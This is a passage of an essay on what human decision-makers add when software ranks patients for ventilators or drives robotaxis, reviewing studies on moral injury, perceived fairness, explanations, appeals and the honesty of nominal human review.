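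The best evidence in this debate comes from crews who fly armed drones from thousands of miles away. Alexander cites one study that found no significant difference in mental-health diagnosis rates between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and other research that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Devitt (2023), in a chapter on military teams of humans and AI, cites an air force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and stresses that most drone pilots have neither PTSD nor moral injury.

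These findings suggest that physical distance doesn't reliably protect people. They are weaker evidence about automation, because people still make every decision in a drone strike. Drone crews may also watch their targets closely through high-definition cameras, whereas a remote triage approver might see only a few numbers. Post-traumatic stress also differs from moral injury, although the two overlap.

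Devitt thinks that working with AI could affect operators in opposite ways. Some may see the decision as the machine's and stop feeling responsible, much as the drone overseers with one option felt less responsible. Others may blame themselves for harm that the system gave them little chance to prevent. Devitt proposes interviewing operators in detail about particular decisions and asking how responsible they felt at each point. Hospitals could do the same with triage nurses, and might find both reactions on the same ward.

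Train drivers are a closer analogy for the safety operator in a robotaxi. When someone steps in front of a fast train, the driver can brake but can't swerve, and the train usually can't stop in time. Some drivers suffer lasting trauma even though everyone agrees they did nothing wrong. An operator whose car hits a pedestrian too quickly for anyone to react is in much the same position, except that the operator's job was to prevent it. While a train driver can be fairly sure nothing more was possible, the operator may keep wondering whether they should have seen the pedestrian half a second earlier.

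Requiring an operator therefore exposes that person to this experience each time they fail to prevent a crash. In the earlier invented example, where operators reduced serious crashes from 10 to 9, the rule would prevent one crash and put an operator in the car for the other nine. That might still be worthwhile, since the prevented crash could have killed somebody.

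## What a human decision-maker gives the people affected

Patients and families want more from a decision-maker than fewer errors. They may want someone to listen before the decision, give reasons for it, reconsider it if they object, and acknowledge what they have lost. For example, a pedestrian's family may want to speak to a human after a crash, even if the operator had no time to brake.

### What is possible in each setting

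Listening to the people affected and reconsidering the decision help only while someone can still change it. The decision-maker can offer reasons and acknowledgement later, and people may want them even if the decision was right.

| | Emergency triage | Ventilator allocation | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Being heard first** | Yes, for a minute or two | Usually through the family, because the patient is too ill to speak | No, except when a city is deciding whether to allow the cars |
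| **Receiving reasons** | Yes | Yes | Afterwards, from the company or an investigator |
| **Appealing** | Yes, while the patient is waiting | Only if the patient can survive until there is an answer | No, though the family can claim compensation |
| **Acknowledgement of the loss** | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the company and perhaps the operator |

In an emergency department, the most useful appeal is informal. A patient whose pain is getting worse asks a nurse to look again, and the nurse moves them up the queue. A complaints office that replies in six weeks can't do this. But listening takes time from other patients. If a nurse spends two more minutes with each of 30 patients, the patient after them waits an extra hour.

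A committee allocating ventilators may have time to hear from families. A family can tell it that a fact in the records is wrong, or that the patient would not want a ventilator, but may also plead. If the committee gives the last ventilator to the patient whose son argues best, someone without visitors may die. Appeals raise the same problem, because a family that wins one takes the ventilator from another patient. To be fair to both patients, the committee would have to hear from the other family too, and find someone to speak for a patient who has no family.

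An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car carried a safety operator, but that gave Herzberg no contact with anyone making a decision about her, since nobody can consult a pedestrian two seconds before a collision. A bereaved family may want to know why the car didn't brake, but an engineer or manager could explain that whether or not the car had an operator.

### How fair each arrangement seems

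Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read about a procedure and rate it. Few of these experiments involve decisions about life and death.

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans recruited online about three kinds of public decision: where to send police, which students to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four arrangements in all three settings and rated it from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

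| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who always does their own analysis as well as seeing the computer's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually relies on the computer's analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| A computer alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the second arrangement fairest and the computer alone least fair. The differences were small, and even the computer alone scored above the midpoint of 4.

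Participants preferred the second arrangement to a human alone partly because they expected it to make better predictions. But they disliked the computer alone even though they expected it to be about as accurate as a human, so they seem to have wanted something from a human besides accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether that was a hearing, an explanation or something different.

The official in the third arrangement made the final decision but analysed only some cases. Participants still rated this arrangement about as fair as a human deciding alone. An institution could therefore gain most of the perceived fairness of a human decision by employing someone who rarely checks the computer's work.

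In other studies, the size of the human's role seems to matter more. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's output alone triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the other, the AI flagged suspicious properties and a civil servant decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the second arrangement as more competent, better-intentioned and more honest. But on a scale from −3 to +3, the rating for good intentions rose only from −1.68 to −0.49, so people still thought poorly of the city's motives.

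Yurrita and colleagues note that earlier studies found no such benefit when the human merely supervised the AI. One of these studies, reported in the same lead researcher's dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), asked 267 people about a bank that had rejected a loan application. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the process seemed, but a right to appeal made it seem fairer. Even with an appeal, participants tended to think the applicant had too little say.

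Formosa and colleagues came closer to triage in a 2022 study of dignity in medicine. According to *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions Over Perception of Trust* (Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues, 2025), participants read about 20 stories in which a human or an AI made a diagnosis or allocated medical resources. They consistently preferred the human and found the AI's decisions dehumanising. They also trusted the AI more when the patient got a good result, so a family whose mother was refused a ventilator might judge it more harshly than the average participant did. However, Yurrita Semperena cites a study by Araujo and colleagues in which people judged algorithms fairer than human experts for high-impact decisions in justice and health.

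Zinopoulos and colleagues also ran their own study, in which more human involvement gave people a greater sense of control but didn't detectably change how much they trusted the AI or how respectful they found it. Trust was lowest in the stories about health. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because its statistics imply that the main analyses included only 50 to 56 of the 103 participants. The participants also imagined using the AI themselves, for example to design a bakery logo, whereas a patient doesn't gain this kind of control when a nurse has more control over the software.

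### Wanting fairness and wanting an advantage

People may also prefer a human because they hope the human will favour them. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for a job at two companies, one where a manager would make the decision and one where an AI would. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, but 76.7% chose the manager. One explained that "The machine doesn't take into account my charm." On average, participants expected a better chance of getting the job if the manager decided.

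In a second experiment, 369 people considered decisions about hiring, redundancies, university places and loans. When the human was biased in their favour, 63% chose the human over an impartial AI, compared with 19% when the human was biased against them. When they knew the human was biased but not in which direction, 63% chose the AI.

A third experiment found a weaker effect. Among 318 people imagining a job interview, 41.4% of those who believed others in their industry looked down on them chose an AI interviewer, compared with 19.3% of those who believed others respected them. Most people who expected prejudice still chose a human.

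Claudy and colleagues didn't study medical care, but the same motives could affect who gets a ventilator. A family may reasonably want a human decision-maker because a human will listen to facts that the software lacks. They may also hope to charm the doctor, and if they succeed, another patient would lose out. Patients who expect prejudice may feel more respected when software decides, provided it really is impartial. The AI in the second experiment was designed to ignore race, age and social class, but real triage software can repeat the biases in its data.

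### Reasons without a human decision

If patients mainly want reasons, a hospital may be able to give those reasons without having a human decide. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read about a refugee who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother applying for a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Either a human or an automated system made the decision, and the authority gave one of five kinds of explanation. The table adapts these explanations to a hospital that has refused a patient a ventilator.

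| Kind of explanation | What the family might hear |
|---|---|
| None | "Your mother will not receive a ventilator." |
| Empty | "We followed the applicable rules." |
| General rule | "Patients with the best chance of survival have priority." |
| Rule and cause | "Her lungs and kidneys are failing, so four other patients have a better chance." |
| Rule and alternative | "She would have received one if her kidneys had been working." |

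Decisions seemed fairer with an explanation specific to the case than with a general one or none. The effect was larger for automated decisions than for human ones, and largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between them. Henning and Langenbach also cite research in which a right to a hearing made automated decisions seem fairer. So some of what people miss in an automated decision may be an explanation or a chance to speak, rather than a human judgement.

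Other experiments disagree about whether people favor the human or the machine when both give the same explanation or assessment. Kuehl and co-authors gave 200 participants identical, thorough explanations of a high-stakes decision, and participants rated the automated system as fairer than the human. But Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people trusted the same assessment less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human. A hospital therefore can't assume that patients will always prefer a human, or that a good explanation will always make up for the lack of a human.

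An explanation that seems fair may also be of little use. A rejected student who learns that she needed a statistics course can take one and reapply, but a patient can't restore her kidney function within a week. Her family can use the explanation mainly to check the hospital's facts. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers should study explanations in relation to people's right to contest a decision. To contest one, people would also need to know why the institution built and adopted the system. The patient's family, for example, would need to know why the hospital chose this score and who approved it.

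None of these experiments tested acknowledgement of a loss. A bereaved family may reasonably want an apology from a person who understands what has happened to them, but that person needn't have approved the ranking.

### "A doctor reviewed it"

Suppose software ranks patients for ventilators and puts a 71-year-old woman just below the cut-off. A doctor approves the list after spending eight seconds on her entry. When her son asks how the hospital decided, a staff member tells him, "a doctor reviewed it."

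The statement is true, and it probably comforts him. He imagines a doctor reading his mother's notes and thinking about her, but the doctor saw only a name and a score. Nobody asked the son anything beforehand. The statement also gives him no more of a reason than "we followed the applicable rules" would have.

It may also stop him from objecting. Suppose the software used a kidney test from before his mother's treatment, and a nurse has told him that her kidneys are now recovering. If staff had told him that software ranked his mother and that nobody had checked the data, he might have asked whether the software had the latest result. Instead, he assumes the doctor knew she was recovering.

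The son is powerless if nothing he says or knows can affect the decision his mother's life depends on. A doctor with time to listen and authority to change the ranking gives him some power, because his news about her kidneys could get her a ventilator. If the doctor instead spends eight seconds approving a score, the son is as powerless as before but no longer realises it, so he sees less reason to try something else, such as asking another doctor to examine her.

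Before stepping into the road, pedestrians often check whether a driver has noticed them. If the operator of a robotaxi returns their look, they may feel safe, even though the software is driving and may not have detected them.

Eight seconds is sometimes enough for a review. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a patient with several failing organs has a worse chance than one whose only problem is her lungs. The length of the review matters less than whether it could have changed the result. Staff can honestly tell the son that a doctor reviewed the ranking if the doctor would have noticed an outdated test and corrected it. If the doctor had no way of seeing when the test was done, that answer is misleading even if the review took ten minutes.

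Staff could tell him that software ranked patients by their chance of survival, that a doctor approved the list without examining his mother again, and that he can ask for a new assessment now. This may be harder to hear, but it lets him act while a new assessment can still help her. Staff might think it kinder not to mention the software, but he may later see a record of how long the review took, and he would then also lose his trust in the people who treated her.

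Even a real right to appeal may not help people who have to use it alone. Yurrita Semperena interviewed people who rent out their homes about how they would contest an automated accusation of illegal letting. They wanted help from the authority and from others in the same position, and the dissertation concludes that ordinary appeals place a considerable burden on individuals. All the interviewees had university degrees, but a few said they would not have read the information about the system if the interview hadn't required it, although some of them spotted problems only by reading it.

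The son has much less time than someone disputing a fine, because his mother may die before he understands how the ranking works. A hospital could check every refusal against the latest test results without waiting for an appeal. It could also give each patient an advocate, which would protect those who have no one to ask questions for them.

### Those who would die from a less accurate process

Giving families a human decision-maker can lead to more deaths if the human is less accurate than the software. Suppose again that a committee would save 90 of 100 patients and software would save 92. If the hospital uses the committee, each family can talk to people who have considered their relative's case, but two more patients die. Those patients were also owed respect, and an institution can hardly respect someone without taking reasonable care to save their life.

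It is easy to overlook the claim of people who would have fared better under the software's decision, because nobody knows who they are. Their families may receive a sincere explanation and apology from the committee and never learn that the software would have chosen differently.

Before anyone falls ill, though, the town's residents could compare the two processes. If they have no reason to expect better or worse treatment than average, they are choosing between a 90% and a 92% chance of survival. Some might accept the lower chance in return for a human judgement, much as some patients refuse treatment they find undignified. But they can't accept it for a neighbour who wants the better chance, and the hospital has to use one process for everyone.

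The hospital could provide most of what families want without having a human rank the patients, so the conflict is smaller than it appears. A doctor could ask each family about the patient beforehand, add any missing facts to the record, explain the software's ranking and have it run again if something was wrong. Correcting facts should make the ranking more accurate, and the doctor could apologize afterwards without affecting accuracy.

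The hospital would still not satisfy someone who agrees with Susienka that a human must make the judgement personally, but that person would have to explain why this requirement justifies the deaths of two patients in every hundred.

Talking with each of 100 families for 20 minutes takes about 33 hours, which doctors in a pandemic might need for treating patients. A social worker or chaplain could have many of these conversations instead, as long as they can get a patient's ranking re-examined. Otherwise, a son may tell a kind listener that his mother's kidney test is out of date, but the old result will stay in the system.
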